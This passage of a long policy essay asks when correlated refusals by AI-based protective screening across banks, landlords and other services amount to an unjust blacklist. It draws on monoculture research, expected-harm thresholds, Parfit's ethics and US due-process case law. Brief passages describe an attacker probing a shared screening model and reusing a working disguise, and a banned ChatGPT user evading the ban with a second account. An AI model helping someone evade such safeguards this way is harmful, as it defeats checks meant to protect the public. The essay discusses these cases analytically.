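In the main experiment, an applicant could fail only by losing to another applicant, whereas a bank's protective check assesses each person alone. A robustness test by Bone and colleagues, in which the models rated one applicant at a time on a scale of 1 to 10, is closer to that situation. Exclusion rates across the demographic groups in this test were 0.4% to 0.9% for base models and 47% to 55% for post-trained ones. This increase would be alarming if it carried over to security, but it is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the score below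 which an applicant counted as rejected.

The main lesson for protective AI is that services can buy different models from different companies and still get correlated denials. The percentages from the simulation don't apply to protective AI, though. The simulated firms read the same documents about each applicant, while a bank and an airline know different things about a customer, which should make them agree less. The simulated firms also turned away most applicants, while a protective check turns away very few people. Finally, attackers often try to pass as somebody else, which job applicants seldom do.

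### Fixed jobs and fixed thresholds

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that in hiring, a shared algorithm usually doesn't leave more people with nothing, though critics of monoculture often assume it does. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and every job gets filled, ten people end up without one whatever algorithms the firms use, though the choice of algorithm may change which ten. Even when firms share a ranking, someone rejected by one firm can be hired by another, because the first firm's favourite is no longer available to the second, which hires the runner-up.

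A serious objection to reading the hiring simulations as forecasts of unemployment is that Kim and colleagues counted interviews, and a firm whose preferred candidates take other jobs will interview more people. When they simulated a market in which firms kept making offers until the jobs were full, successful applicants did better under a single shared model than under diverse ones, because they tended to get several offers and could choose among them.

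Hedden and Raghavan grant that the result changes if firms hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. An applicant who can try many different algorithms is then more likely to pass at least one. They set this case aside for hiring because it would mean that using diverse algorithms creates jobs, and they see no evidence for that.

Refusing one person a bank account doesn't normally free an account for someone else. A bank that refuses the microbiologist because her risk score is too high just has one fewer customer. Ten banks with different checks would therefore open accounts for more people than ten banks with the same check. Email and phone contracts work the same way.

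The objection would also fail if the number of refusals were fixed. Suppose every bank refused exactly the riskiest 1% of applicants, perhaps because it had staff to investigate only that many. Each bank would refuse the same number of people whether the banks shared a model or used independent ones. But the shared model would refuse the same 500,000 people everywhere, while independent models would leave almost nobody without an account. The argument about jobs works because a person can take only one job, which leaves the others for somebody else. Bank accounts aren't scarce in this way. Hedden and Raghavan reach a similar conclusion about film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor and a shared ranking would probably exclude more people.

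The objection does apply to some of the ten services in the microbiologist's table. In a city with too few flats, a landlord who turns her away will let the flat to someone else, who would otherwise have gone without. A shared flag then affects who is homeless more than how many people are homeless. The same goes for contracts on a job platform and seats on a full plane. Even there, she may be worse off than an applicant with a low ranking. That applicant gets a flat once enough better candidates have found one, but a landlord who considers her dangerous might leave the flat empty.

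Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to soften monoculture's effects. If every firm relies on the same algorithm, a firm that looks for other information can hire good people whom the rest have overlooked. Competition is likely to be a weaker remedy for protective refusals than for hiring. A bank could in principle interview people whom the shared model rejects, but it would gain only a few ordinary accounts and would risk being known as the one that served a terrorist after nine others had refused him.

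### What a more accurate shared model would change

The comparison so far assumes that the shared model is only as good as each of the checks it replaced. It might well be better, because its developer could learn from the records of all ten services and spend more on testing than any of them could alone. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm than when they result from many algorithms interacting.

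Suppose the shared model wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people instead of 1%, and catches 99% of attackers instead of 90%. It would exclude 50,000 innocent people, but most people would be better off than with ten independent checks of the original quality. An innocent person's chance of being refused at least once would fall from 9.6% to 0.1%, and an attacker's chance of success would fall from 65% to 1%.

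The remaining disadvantage is that 50,000 people could not get an account anywhere. Independent checks cause five million refusals, each of which might take someone an afternoon to fix at another bank. The better model would do more total harm to innocent people if exclusion by all ten banks were over 100 times as bad as one refusal. With the original error rate, a shared model would do more harm if exclusion were over ten times as bad. A hundred afternoons is about ten weeks of full-time work. Losing access to banking for years could easily be worse than that, but an exclusion corrected within a few days would not be. So the case for a shared model depends on both its accuracy and how quickly people can get its errors reversed. This comparison counts only harm to innocent applicants. If the extra attackers would have killed many people, stopping them could outweigh all of that harm.

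One way to build a better shared model is to combine many different ones, which computer scientists call ensembling. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of their quality. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms with one equally accurate shared estimate. Firms that all used the average of the separate estimates did best.

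The same approach could in theory work extremely well for security. If the shared system ran all ten independent checks on every applicant and refused only people with at least five flags, it would exclude about one innocent person in 50 million and miss about one attacker in 7,000. But this ensemble depends on independent errors even more than the two-flag rule does. If one million innocent people look odd on every check, as in the earlier example, it would exclude about 367,000 of them. Hedden and Raghavan themselves consider fully independent errors implausible, because algorithms tend to learn from overlapping data and use similar information about a person.

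Improving models may not make their errors more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate language models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) reports that, in systems already in use, improving models mostly did not reduce their tendency to fail the same people. Cases that human experts found difficult explained only part of this pattern. As protective models improve, they may refuse fewer innocent people, but those they do refuse may gain less by switching to another service.

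Mistakes can also be harder to discover when everyone uses the same model. Hedden and Raghavan think this may be the strongest objection to monoculture. In their simulations, people repeatedly chose between two options and learned only how the chosen one turned out. When everyone had the same information, a run of bad luck could lead them all to abandon the better option. Separate groups gave that option several chances, and society as a whole identified it more often. Hiring partly avoids the problem because firms cannot all hire the same favourite and must try other people.

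Banks have no such need to accept people they distrust. If one bank out of ten accepts the microbiologist and she uses the account for two years to pay rent and buy groceries, the other nine have a reason to think they misjudged her. If all ten refuse her, nobody collects that evidence, and the developer may count her as an attacker the model stopped.

An attacker could test a shared model by applying to the least important of the ten services, then use the disguise that worked there at the other nine. Hedden and Raghavan describe earlier theoretical work in which candidates can improve their scores without improving themselves, and in which this is most worthwhile when there is only one evaluation to aim at. They reply that separate algorithms can also reward such gaming, since a candidate may do well to study one firm and ignore the rest. Their reply applies strongly to an attacker who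 needs only one account, because he can look for the weakest of ten separate checks. But an attacker who needs several services, as someone assembling a weapon might, would have to get past each separate check, whereas fooling a shared model once may get him into all ten.

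## Does a set of defensible refusals make a defensible exclusion?

All ten services had a reason for refusing the microbiologist that a reviewer might accept. Someone defending the overall result could argue from the parts to the whole:

1. A service may refuse a person who poses a small risk, if the refusal costs her little.
2. Each refusal costs her little, because other services will take her.
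3. So each refusal is defensible.
4. So all the refusals together are defensible.

Most people would grant the first premise. The second is a prediction about what other services will do, and it fails when refusals are correlated. An innocent woman refused by one bank can usually get an account at the next if the banks run independent checks, but not if they all use the same model.

The step from 3 to 4 relies on the same prediction. A person can safely skip any one meal, but only because she will eat the others.

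### The threshold for one service and for ten

A simple calculation shows how much the prediction matters. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a threat, *c* the cost to her of a refusal if she is innocent, and *L* the loss that refusing her would prevent if she is not. Refusing her does an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *c*, while serving her does an expected harm of *p* × *L*. Refusing is therefore better when

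*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

Suppose refusing someone does 100 units of harm if she is innocent, perhaps an afternoon of filling in forms, and prevents 10,000 units of harm if she is a threat. Refusing her reduces expected harm if the probability that she is a threat is above a threshold of 100 / 10,100, or about 1%.

If ten services would each suffer a separate loss, *L* is 100,000. If ten refusals cost an innocent person ten times as much as one, *c* is 1,000 and the threshold is still 1%. The argument from parts to whole depends on the unstated assumption that her costs add up this way. But losing all ten services might cost her 50,000, because she could no longer earn a living or rent a home. The threshold would then be 50,000 / 150,000, or about 33%.

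Consider someone with a 5% chance of being a threat, who falls between the two thresholds.

| Who decides | Expected harm if refused | Expected harm if served |
|---|---|---|
| One service, which assumes that others will take her | 95 | 500 |
| All ten services, deciding together | 47,500 | 5,000 |

Each service would refuse her and, by its own estimate, avoid 405 units of harm. Together, the refusals would cause 42,500 more units of harm than serving her everywhere would.

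Some of the ten services could also refuse her while others accept her. Suppose all ten are banks and she needs only one account. Nine refusals together do her 900 units of harm, and the tenth does the other 49,100. The best outcome is then for nine banks to refuse her and one to accept her, for an expected harm of only 1,355. The tenth bank should refuse her only if the chance that she is a threat exceeds 83%.

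A bank rarely knows whether it is the tenth to refuse a customer, but it can allow for the possibility. If there is a 1% chance that the other nine will all refuse an innocent person it has flagged, the expected cost of its own refusal rises from 100 to 590, and its threshold for refusing rises from 1% to nearly 6%. If the chance is 10%, the threshold is 33%. To set its threshold, a bank therefore needs to know how often the others' mistakes coincide with its own, but not what they decided about a particular customer.

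Premise 2 also has an awkward consequence for the other side of the calculation. If other banks will take an innocent woman, they will probably take an attacker too, and one bank's refusal prevents little. If no other bank will take him, the refusal may prevent a great deal, but an innocent person refused in the same circumstances loses everything. A bank that combines the low cost of the first situation with the high benefit of the second makes refusal look better than it is in either. (This doesn't apply to losses that fall on the service itself, such as fraud against the bank or an attack on board a plane.)

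When the harm happens elsewhere, the ten losses may be a single loss. If an attacker needs only one account to cause a loss of 10,000, and it takes all ten refusals to stop him, the threshold for refusing him everywhere is 50,000 / 60,000, or 83%. But if the loss is a pandemic worth 10 million units, the threshold falls to 0.5%, roughly the microbiologist's probability after one flag. The formula can therefore support total exclusion on slight suspicion, provided that the exclusion would prevent the pandemic. In the microbiologist's case, the DNA supplier's refusal might provide most of that protection. Once it has refused, refusals by the landlord and the email provider prevent little more, but they hurt her as much as before.

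These results depend heavily on the figure for total exclusion. If losing all ten services harmed an innocent person by 5,000 units instead of 50,000, the joint threshold in the first example would be just under 5%, and the ten services would be right to refuse the person with a 5% chance of being a threat.

### Whether one bad refusal wrongs anyone

Expected harm is only one way to judge a refusal. A person might also complain that a service wronged her by refusing her for a silly reason, regardless of how much the refusal harmed her. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that a single arbitrary refusal usually wrongs nobody, but that exclusion across a whole sector can wrong the person excluded. They discuss hiring and lending, in cases where firms may choose their own criteria.

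Creel and Hellman first ask what "arbitrary" could mean. The most plausible meaning is "unreasonable", since applicants have no general right to predictable decisions and an algorithm can't be called unconstrained by rules. Whether a decision is reasonable depends on whose interests it has to serve. If a lender has a duty to serve the public or the borrower, then breaking that duty is the wrong, and arbitrariness adds nothing to it. If the lender has to serve only its own aims, the complaint is that its tool serves those aims badly. They find this an odd complaint for a borrower, since lenders don't owe it to borrowers to make money efficiently.

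In one of Creel and Hellman's examples, a manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces is foolish but doesn't wrong the other candidates. But they hold that a firm does wrong people it rejects because of their race, and that it may wrong applicants who relied on its announced criteria if it then ignores those criteria.

Creel and Hellman think the position changes when many firms use the same tool, or different tools trained on the same data. Excluding someone from a large share of important opportunities needs a justification, and an arbitrary tool can't provide one. Even a tool that works well may not justify the exclusion, because the benefit to each company is a weak reason for shutting someone out of a sector. The more firms exclude someone, and the more important the opportunities they control, the stronger the justification has to be. Creel and Hellman don't fully defend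 the premise that broad exclusion is objectionable, but they point out that several moral theories would support it, including theories about developing people's capacities, protecting their autonomy and preventing social hierarchies.

On this view, a landlord who refuses the microbiologist because she has no employer might not wrong her, even if his software learned that rule from an accident in its data. But if all ten services refuse her because of the same accident, somebody owes her a reason, and there isn't one. The argument is less decisive when the check works, because a bank that refuses people to prevent mass killings has a better reason than profit. Creel and Hellman's account leaves open whether that reason is good enough.

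Their proposed remedy also works less well for security than for hiring. They suggest that firms keep several models of similar quality and pick one at random for each decision, so that one model's quirks don't exclude the same applicant every time. But an attacker who kept applying would get the same fresh chances as an innocent applicant.

### Judging a refusal together with the others

Creel and Hellman explain why the exclusion needs a justification, but not how ten harmless-looking refusals could each be wrong. The philosopher Derek Parfit offered an answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to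 a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself.

Some of the microbiologist's refusals have this structure. She can't work without both a profile on the job platform, which brings her clients, and an account with the payment processor, which lets them pay her by card. If only one company reversed its refusal, she would still lack either clients or a way for them to pay her. Each company can therefore show that its own refusal changed nothing, even though the two refusals together have ended her career.

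Parfit limits the blame to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The DNA supplier also refused her, but she doesn't need synthetic DNA to advise a maker of air filters. So the supplier isn't responsible for the loss of her work, though it may be responsible for other harms.

With ten interchangeable banks, each refusal does make a difference, because any one bank could have ended the exclusion by accepting her. Parfit argued against dividing an outcome equally among those who contribute to it. In one of his examples, a man can help three others rescue 100 trapped miners, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If he leaves, someone else will take his place with the miners. His share of the first rescue would be 25 lives, but he should plainly save the ten. By the same reasoning, a bank that knows the other nine have refused her should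 consider the 49,100 units that its own decision controls, not a one-tenth share of the harm (5,000 units), even though the same is true of each of the other nine.

One could reply to Parfit that the two gunmen did wrong as a pair but neither did so individually. In the microbiologist's case, that would leave a wrong that no particular company had a duty to put right. A more practical limit on Parfit's view is what each party knows. Under his principle, people who each contribute a little to a serious harm act wrongly if they know that enough others are doing the same. A bank that doesn't know anyone else has refused her doesn't meet that condition.

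Computer science has a related problem. *Fairness Under Composition* (2019), by Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento, shows that a system can fail a standard called individual fairness even when every classifier it combines meets that standard. Individual fairness requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly, so two people's chances of a given outcome may differ by no more than the people differ in ways relevant to the task.

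For example, suppose ten independent checks each have a 1% chance of flagging one woman and a 2% chance of flagging another, and the women's circumstances justify a gap of one percentage point but no more. Each check is fair on its own. But if one flag blocks a person everywhere, the first woman has a 9.6% chance of exclusion and the second an 18.3% chance, a gap of almost nine points.

Correlation can create a gap even when the women's chances at every service are identical. Suppose each of ten banks has a 10% chance of refusing each woman. The first woman's refusals are independent, so the chance that all ten banks refuse her is one in ten billion. The second woman's refusals all depend on one unusual fact about her, so the chance that all ten refuse her is 10%. An auditor could examine any one bank and find that it treated the two women equally.

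### Who answers for the sum

If one company supplies the model behind all ten refusals, it can't rely on premise 2, because the other services she might turn to are its customers too. An AI system can't pay damages or apologise, so the company that runs it has to bear any responsibility for what the system could foresee.

The company can foresee that its errors will exclude some people everywhere, even if it doesn't know who they are, because it knows roughly how many services use its model and can estimate how often the model is wrong. It is harder to foresee that the microbiologist in particular will lose ten services, because the company would have to link the bank's query about her to the landlord's. A record of such links would also make it much easier to build a blacklist. So it seems fair to expect the company to limit how many people its errors exclude, but less clearly fair to expect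 it to keep track of each one.

The company could reply that it only supplies a score and its customers decide whom to refuse. Canada's privacy commissioner rejected a similar defence in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Who Is Responsible When AI Is Misused*. X Corp. and xAI had argued that users were responsible for the sexualised deepfakes they made with the chatbot Grok, because users wrote the prompts. The commissioner found that organisations that design, deploy and sell AI systems remain accountable for how those systems handle personal information. The finding is only an analogy here, because it concerns images and consent under privacy law. If anything, a protective AI's developer has a weaker excuse than xAI, which could call the deepfakes misuse, because the services use the developer's scores as intended.

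The bank is still responsible even if the developer is too. A bank that knows its competitors have bought the same model can work out that they may also refuse the people it refuses.

When services copy one another's refusals, the microbiologist may be the only one who knows about all ten. She could give the bank the knowledge that Parfit's principle requires by showing it nine letters of refusal, but the bank might well treat each as a reason to refuse her.

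### People whom every service should refuse

Some people probably should lose access almost everywhere. Someone with a 90% chance of planning an attack is above every threshold calculated so far, including the 83% for ten banks that must all refuse him to prevent a single loss. This is a good reason to reject the view that systemic exclusion is always wrong. But it defends the exclusion by weighing total harm against total benefit, and the argument from parts to whole was supposed to make that weighing unnecessary.

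It also doesn't settle how much he should lose. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) apply the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, the narrow points through which people must pass to reach opportunities. They judge a bottleneck by its legitimacy (how well its operators can justify it) and its severity (how many people and opportunities it affects, and how strictly it controls them). They argue that a bottleneck can be severe enough to warrant intervention even if it is legitimate.

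A protective AI used by every bank would be a severe bottleneck for the people it refused, however accurate it was. Jain and colleagues' argument implies that even when there is a good reason for each refusal, someone should look for another route, such as a restricted account that can receive wages but can't send money abroad. It doesn't imply that banks must give known attackers ordinary accounts. The threshold calculation also supports looking for other routes, because refusing a suspected attacker synthetic DNA may prevent a great deal of harm, while refusing to treat his broken leg prevents almost none.

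Jain and colleagues also imagine a society in which one algorithm controls all opportunities but excludes only 1% of people, and a different 1% each year. They consider this compatible with real opportunity for everyone, because people excluded one year have other chances later. On this view, a shared protective model would be much less objectionable if its mistakes affected different people over time. But a flag based on something a person once did will tend to exclude the same person year after year.

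Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm is unfair, even if it gives some people no chance. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something indivisible should get equal chances of receiving it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that job applicants don't have equal claims, because some are better qualified. Broome thinks people with unequal claims should get chances in proportion to them, but Hedden and Raghavan suggest that fairness may simply require giving the job to whoever has the strongest claim.

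They add that a system with all-or-nothing chances might still come closer to Broome's ideal than one that gives everybody some chance. If two applicants ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving them 100% and 0% is closer than giving them 50% each.

That argument has some force for jobs, but for bank accounts it supports separate checks. Suppose a person's claim to an account is proportional to the probability that she is harmless. After one flag, the microbiologist should have about a 99.5% chance of getting one. A shared model that flags her gives her no chance. Ten separate checks that each flagged her 40% of the time, as in the earlier example of people with unusual traits, would give her about a 99.99% chance of getting at least one account. And since accounts aren't scarce, a bank doesn't have to choose between her and a less suspicious customer.

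Hedden and Raghavan also discuss whether a shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless every year. They expect any decent algorithm to take account of things that change, such as new qualifications and recent performance at work. The microbiologist can't easily benefit from this, because she can't build a record of using a bank account responsibly if no bank gives her one.

### Dangerous people who try again elsewhere

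Separate checks also give an attacker more chances to get in, as in the previous section's example. Someone could use a mass shooting in Canada to argue that companies should share their judgments about dangerous people.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. They said about a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police (relayed in Seal (2026), *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack*). OpenAI decided not to alert them. Its rule was to contact the police only about "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in CityNews (2026), *Tumbler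 Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*).

The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT. AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI later told the Canadian government she had a second account, which the company found only after the police named her. The company then passed that account to the police. It also said that under its changed rules it would now refer the account it banned in June to them.

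The case shows that a person-level denial can fail even within one company, and that a company can suspect someone of dangerous intentions without anyone outside learning of it. It is weak evidence for sharing between companies, because both accounts were with OpenAI. A shared register would have helped with the second account only if it had enabled OpenAI to recognise someone OpenAI had already banned.

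There is also no evidence that other companies had refused her earlier and kept quiet. CityNews mentions that the gaming platform Roblox, where she had made a game about shooting people in a mall, banned her. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reports that Roblox removed her account the day after the attack. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that YouTube also removed a channel linked to her after the attack. If OpenAI had warned both companies in June, they might have closed her accounts sooner, but she would still have had access to weapons.

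A warning to the police might have mattered more, because police can investigate and seize guns. That is uncertain, though, because the police already knew about her mental health history and, according to The Straits Times, had once removed guns from her home and later returned them. Referring someone to the police is action against a person, the last of the four steps in the first section. It differs from asking her bank or landlord to refuse her, and one company can do it without telling any other company.

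More referrals would also reach more harmless people. OpenAI defended its high threshold partly by citing users' privacy and the distress an unannounced police visit can cause. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, told The Straits Times that it would be a mistake to turn AI companies into a private surveillance arm of the police. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called OpenAI's decision a missed opportunity, though she acknowledged that protecting privacy is difficult. Choosing between their views would require knowing how many other users OpenAI had banned after similar conversations, and how many of them went on to hurt anyone.

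British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation into OpenAI's handling of the case in June 2026, and in September it ordered the company to produce documents. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that by 30 October, OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The investigation focuses on how ChatGPT used personal information, including whether its responses could influence behaviour. Several victims and their families are also suing the company.

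## When a set of refusals becomes a blacklist

US courts have had to decide when a run of separate refusals amounts to a ban, most often after the federal government stopped buying from a company. An agency can formally exclude a contractor by debarring it for a set period or suspending it during an investigation. In both cases, the agency owes the contractor due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. An official could try to avoid that procedure by repeatedly rejecting the company's bids. Lawyers sometimes call this de facto debarment. Agencies generally may not do it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*.

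### Contracts refused one at a time

Old Dominion Dairy Products was a small family business that did almost nothing but sell milk to American military bases overseas. In March 1979 it was the lowest bidder for contracts in Okinawa and Yokohama. An analyst who had helped audit the company reported three billing disputes as signs of dishonesty. The contracting officer in Okinawa read the report on 21 March, concluded that the company lacked integrity, and rejected its bid.

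The finding reached Yokohama the same day. The officer there had also asked a base in Korea about the company and heard that its work was "at least satisfactory", but he relied solely on what Okinawa had sent him. For five days officials discussed the contracts with Old Dominion without mentioning the accusation. They then gave both contracts to higher bidders. The Okinawa contract went for about $1.4 million more. Losing the contracts effectively put the company out of business.

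In *Old Dominion Dairy Products, Inc. v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the company even though each officer had a reasonable basis for his refusal and nobody had alleged bad faith. The court held that before the government bars a contractor from virtually all government work because of alleged dishonesty, it must disclose the charges as soon as possible and give the contractor some chance to answer them.

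Two refusals were enough because the finding would have counted against Old Dominion in every later bid. The government's lawyer conceded that the case would be no different if the company had lost eight contracts. So two defensible refusals could add up to an unlawful ban, which the argument from parts to whole denies. But the judges faulted the procedure. They didn't decide that the company was honest, award it the contracts, or require a formal hearing. They pointed out that officials could have wired the report to the company as easily as to Yokohama.

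Two years earlier, the federal trial court in the District of Columbia had found a similar ban in *Art-Metal-USA, Inc. v. Solomon* (1978). Art Metal was the government's largest supplier of metal office furniture. On 24 August 1978 the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, awarded it a $9.4 million contract for filing cabinets. The agency cancelled the contract by telegram the same day, "for the convenience of the government", and then did not respond to four other bids from Art Metal.

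Newspapers had recently accused Art Metal of supplying inferior goods. When GSA's head asked who had made the award, the official responsible said he had known of no reason not to make it. "Don't you read the newspapers?" the head replied. Officials later testified that they had nothing to corroborate the articles and that they would award the company nothing while an investigation continued. Nobody could say when the investigation would end.

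GSA argued that it had suspended some contracts rather than a contractor, and that de facto debarment did not exist. Judge Harold Greene rejected both arguments. Art Metal had no right to any particular contract, but GSA could not blacklist it without the procedures debarment requires, whatever the agency called its actions. He ordered GSA to reinstate the contract and treat the company's bids like anyone else's. The order became permanent in January 1979, according to the contracting website Wifcon.

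Later courts have allowed such claims but made them hard to prove. Under a 2001 test, quoted in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The Government's Just Not That Into You* (2019), a contractor must show that an agency has either said it will award the contractor no future contracts or shown this by its conduct. That usually requires evidence that the company competed and lost many times, often with the lowest bid and for different kinds of work.

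Broad exclusion can be enough for de facto debarment even if the contractor keeps some government work, according to LexPlug's *Phillips v. Mabus Case Brief*. In that case, summarised in Midpage's *Phillips v. Mabus* (2012), a naval design firm sued after losing Navy work amid rumours of fraudulent billing. The court found the firm's claim of de facto debarment plausible and let it proceed.

On the other hand, a striking pattern of exclusion may not be enough to prove a blacklist. Wifcon reproduces part of a ruling on Army trucking contracts. The Army had chosen 20 companies, none of them a prime contractor under the previous arrangement. NCL, an unsuccessful bidder, alleged a politically motivated blacklist, but the court held that it had not shown one.

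An agency can also use the absence of a formal order as a defence. When Highview Engineering sued the Army Corps of Engineers, the Corps conceded that it had given the company no process but argued that it owed none because no de facto debarment had occurred, according to the opinion on Justia. The operator of a protective AI that only supplies scores could likewise deny that there was any ban to appeal.

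### Names circulated to shops

The procurement cases concern a single large buyer. Ten separate services that receive the same warning about a microbiologist are more like shops that receive a name from the police.

In January 1969 the police chief of Hartford, Wisconsin, posted a notice in the city's liquor outlets about a resident, Norma Grace Constantineau. It forbade the outlets to sell or give her intoxicating liquor for a year, under threat of penalties, according to the trial court's ruling in *Constantineau v. Grager* (E.D. Wis. 1969). State law allowed such notices for people whose heavy drinking had certain effects, such as exposing their families to poverty. Nobody notified her or gave her a hearing first. In oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, a lawyer later conceded that the record contained no findings about her.

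In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for a woman after a police chief posted notices in liquor stores forbidding sales to her. The Court reasoned that some people would see the posting as a sign of illness but others would see it as a badge of disgrace, so the state owed her notice and a chance to be heard.

Edward Davis, a newspaper photographer in Louisville, Kentucky, had less success. In late 1972 two local police chiefs sent about 800 merchants a flyer with five pages of photographs headed "Active Shoplifters". Davis appeared in it because police had arrested him for shoplifting the previous year. He had pleaded not guilty, and the charge was still pending when the flyer went out. A judge dismissed it shortly afterward. His supervisor let him keep his job but warned him not to get into a similar situation again. Davis claimed that the flyer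 would damage his job prospects and make him afraid to enter shops.

In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Davis five to three. The majority accepted that he might suffer these harms and said he appeared to have an ordinary defamation claim under state law. But they held that reputation alone is neither "liberty" nor "property", the interests at issue that due process protects. They feared that a ruling for Davis would turn almost every injury an official inflicted into a constitutional case.

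The majority also reinterpreted the earlier decision. Constantineau had lost more than her good name, they wrote, because the notice took away her right under state law to buy liquor like anyone else. Under the resulting rule, which lawyers call "stigma-plus", an official who damages someone's reputation owes that person due process only if the person also loses something more tangible, such as a government job or a legal right.

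Justice William Brennan objected in his dissent that police could now brand innocent people as criminals without a trial. The legal scholar Mitnick describes the critical commentary as "immediate, extensive, and scathing", but the Court later reaffirmed and extended the rule. The government tried to rely on *Paul* in Old Dominion's case, but the D.C. Circuit concluded that the company met the rule because it had lost its contracts as well as its reputation.

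The Hartford notice required shops to refuse Constantineau, while the Louisville flyer left them free to serve Davis and keep an eye on him. A shared flag usually works like the Louisville flyer, since the bank or landlord that receives it makes the final decision.

Suppose all 800 merchants had chosen to turn Davis away. He would have been worse off than Constantineau, who could still buy everything except liquor. But his legal rights would not have changed, so on a strict reading of *Paul* he would have had no constitutional claim. A legal test based only on lost rights will therefore miss an exclusion made up of voluntary refusals. Detecting one requires finding out what the recipients of a warning did in response.

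### Restrictions that pile up after a conviction

Constantineau lost access to one product, whereas a criminal conviction can lead to restrictions in many parts of life, which different lawmakers impose for different reasons.

Civil death, a punishment the United States borrowed from English law, took away most of a convicted person's civil rights and legal protections. In *The New Civil Death*, Chin (2012) recounts that it faded away in the mid-twentieth century, as policymakers recognised that almost everyone convicted of a crime eventually rejoins society. He argues that it has since returned without the name. Tens of thousands of federal, state and local rules limit where convicted people may work or live and which public benefits they can receive. Most people convicted of felonies don't go to prison, so Chin thinks that for many of them these restrictions are the most serious and lasting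 effect of conviction.

Many of the rules may make sense on their own. A ban on convicted fraudsters managing pension funds, for instance, is easy to defend. Courts have usually treated such rules as regulation rather than punishment, and have rejected nearly all constitutional challenges to them. Only the rules' combined effect makes the comparison with civil death plausible. The comparison fits the microbiologist imperfectly, because the people subject to these rules have been convicted of a crime and she hasn't been accused of one, but if anything that difference strengthens her claim to a hearing.

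Courts have sometimes considered the combined effect of sex-offender registry restrictions. The US Constitution forbids a state to increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it, so if registration is a punishment, a state can't impose it for crimes that predate the law. In *Smith v. Doe* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld Alaska's early registry. Midpage's *John Does v. Richard Snyder* (2016) summarises the test from that case, under which courts consider whether the legislature intended to punish and whether the law's effects are punitive.

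Michigan's registry began in 1994 as a non-public record for the police, and legislators repeatedly expanded it, according to the Sixth Circuit's *John Does v. Richard Snyder* (2016). The expanded rules restricted where registered people could live, work and "loiter", and required them to report in person. They also sorted people into tiers meant to reflect how dangerous they were, without assessing anyone individually.

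The judges considered these burdens together, in a passage that the ACLU of Michigan quotes in *Does v. Snyder* (2017). They found "scant evidence" that the restrictions made communities safer, and considered the system far more troubling than Alaska's. They unanimously concluded that the Michigan system's effects were punitive, so the state could not apply the new restrictions retroactively. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Michigan sex offender registration amendments held unconstitutional* shows that they also cited courts in five states, including Alaska, that had reached similar conclusions about such laws. The judges accepted that states may pass some retroactive registry laws.

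Michigan turned a police record into a punishment through a series of amendments, though perhaps no single amendment was decisive. A shared flag could change in the same way if its keeper opened it to one industry after another. The entry about the microbiologist would stay the same, but it would harm her more with each industry added.

### Five criteria

No court has adopted a general test for when refusals by separate companies amount to a blacklist. The following five criteria are a synthesis of the cases above.

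1. **Breadth.** How many of the providers of a particular service refuse her? Old Dominion faced exclusion from virtually all government work, but *Phillips* suggests that a few remaining openings don't disprove a ban.
2. **Essential services affected.** How badly do the refusals impair ordinary life? Losing access to liquor is much less serious than losing a home or the means to earn a living.
3. **Duration.** The D.C. Circuit had earlier tolerated suspending a contractor for up to a month without letting it respond. Art Metal's exclusion had no end date.
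4. **Common source.** Do the refusals go back to one judgment, as both of Old Dominion's went back to one report?
5. **Recourse.** Can she find out about the judgment, answer it and get it reversed?

Breadth and a common source determine whether a set of refusals is a blacklist. If only a few providers refuse her, she can use the others. If many refuse her for unrelated reasons, she may be as badly off as if she were blacklisted, but the cause is bad luck or her own record. The other three criteria determine how serious a blacklist is. They can't all be necessary for a blacklist, because the Hartford notice was plainly one even though nobody needs liquor.

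A blacklist can still be justified, for instance against someone who is very probably planning an attack, but even then the person listed should have a chance to show that they are the wrong person.

The breadth of the microbiologist's exclusion is easy to misjudge because her ten services are all of different kinds. It depends less on the number of refusals than on how many of each service's competitors use the same AI.

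| Refusals | Most competitors decide for themselves | Nearly all competitors use the same AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two: DNA supplier and AI assistant | No blacklist, because she can go elsewhere | A narrow blacklist, covering things she can probably work without |
| Five: also cloud host, job platform and airline | Probably no blacklist, though her work suffers while she finds replacements | A blacklist that could end her freelance career |
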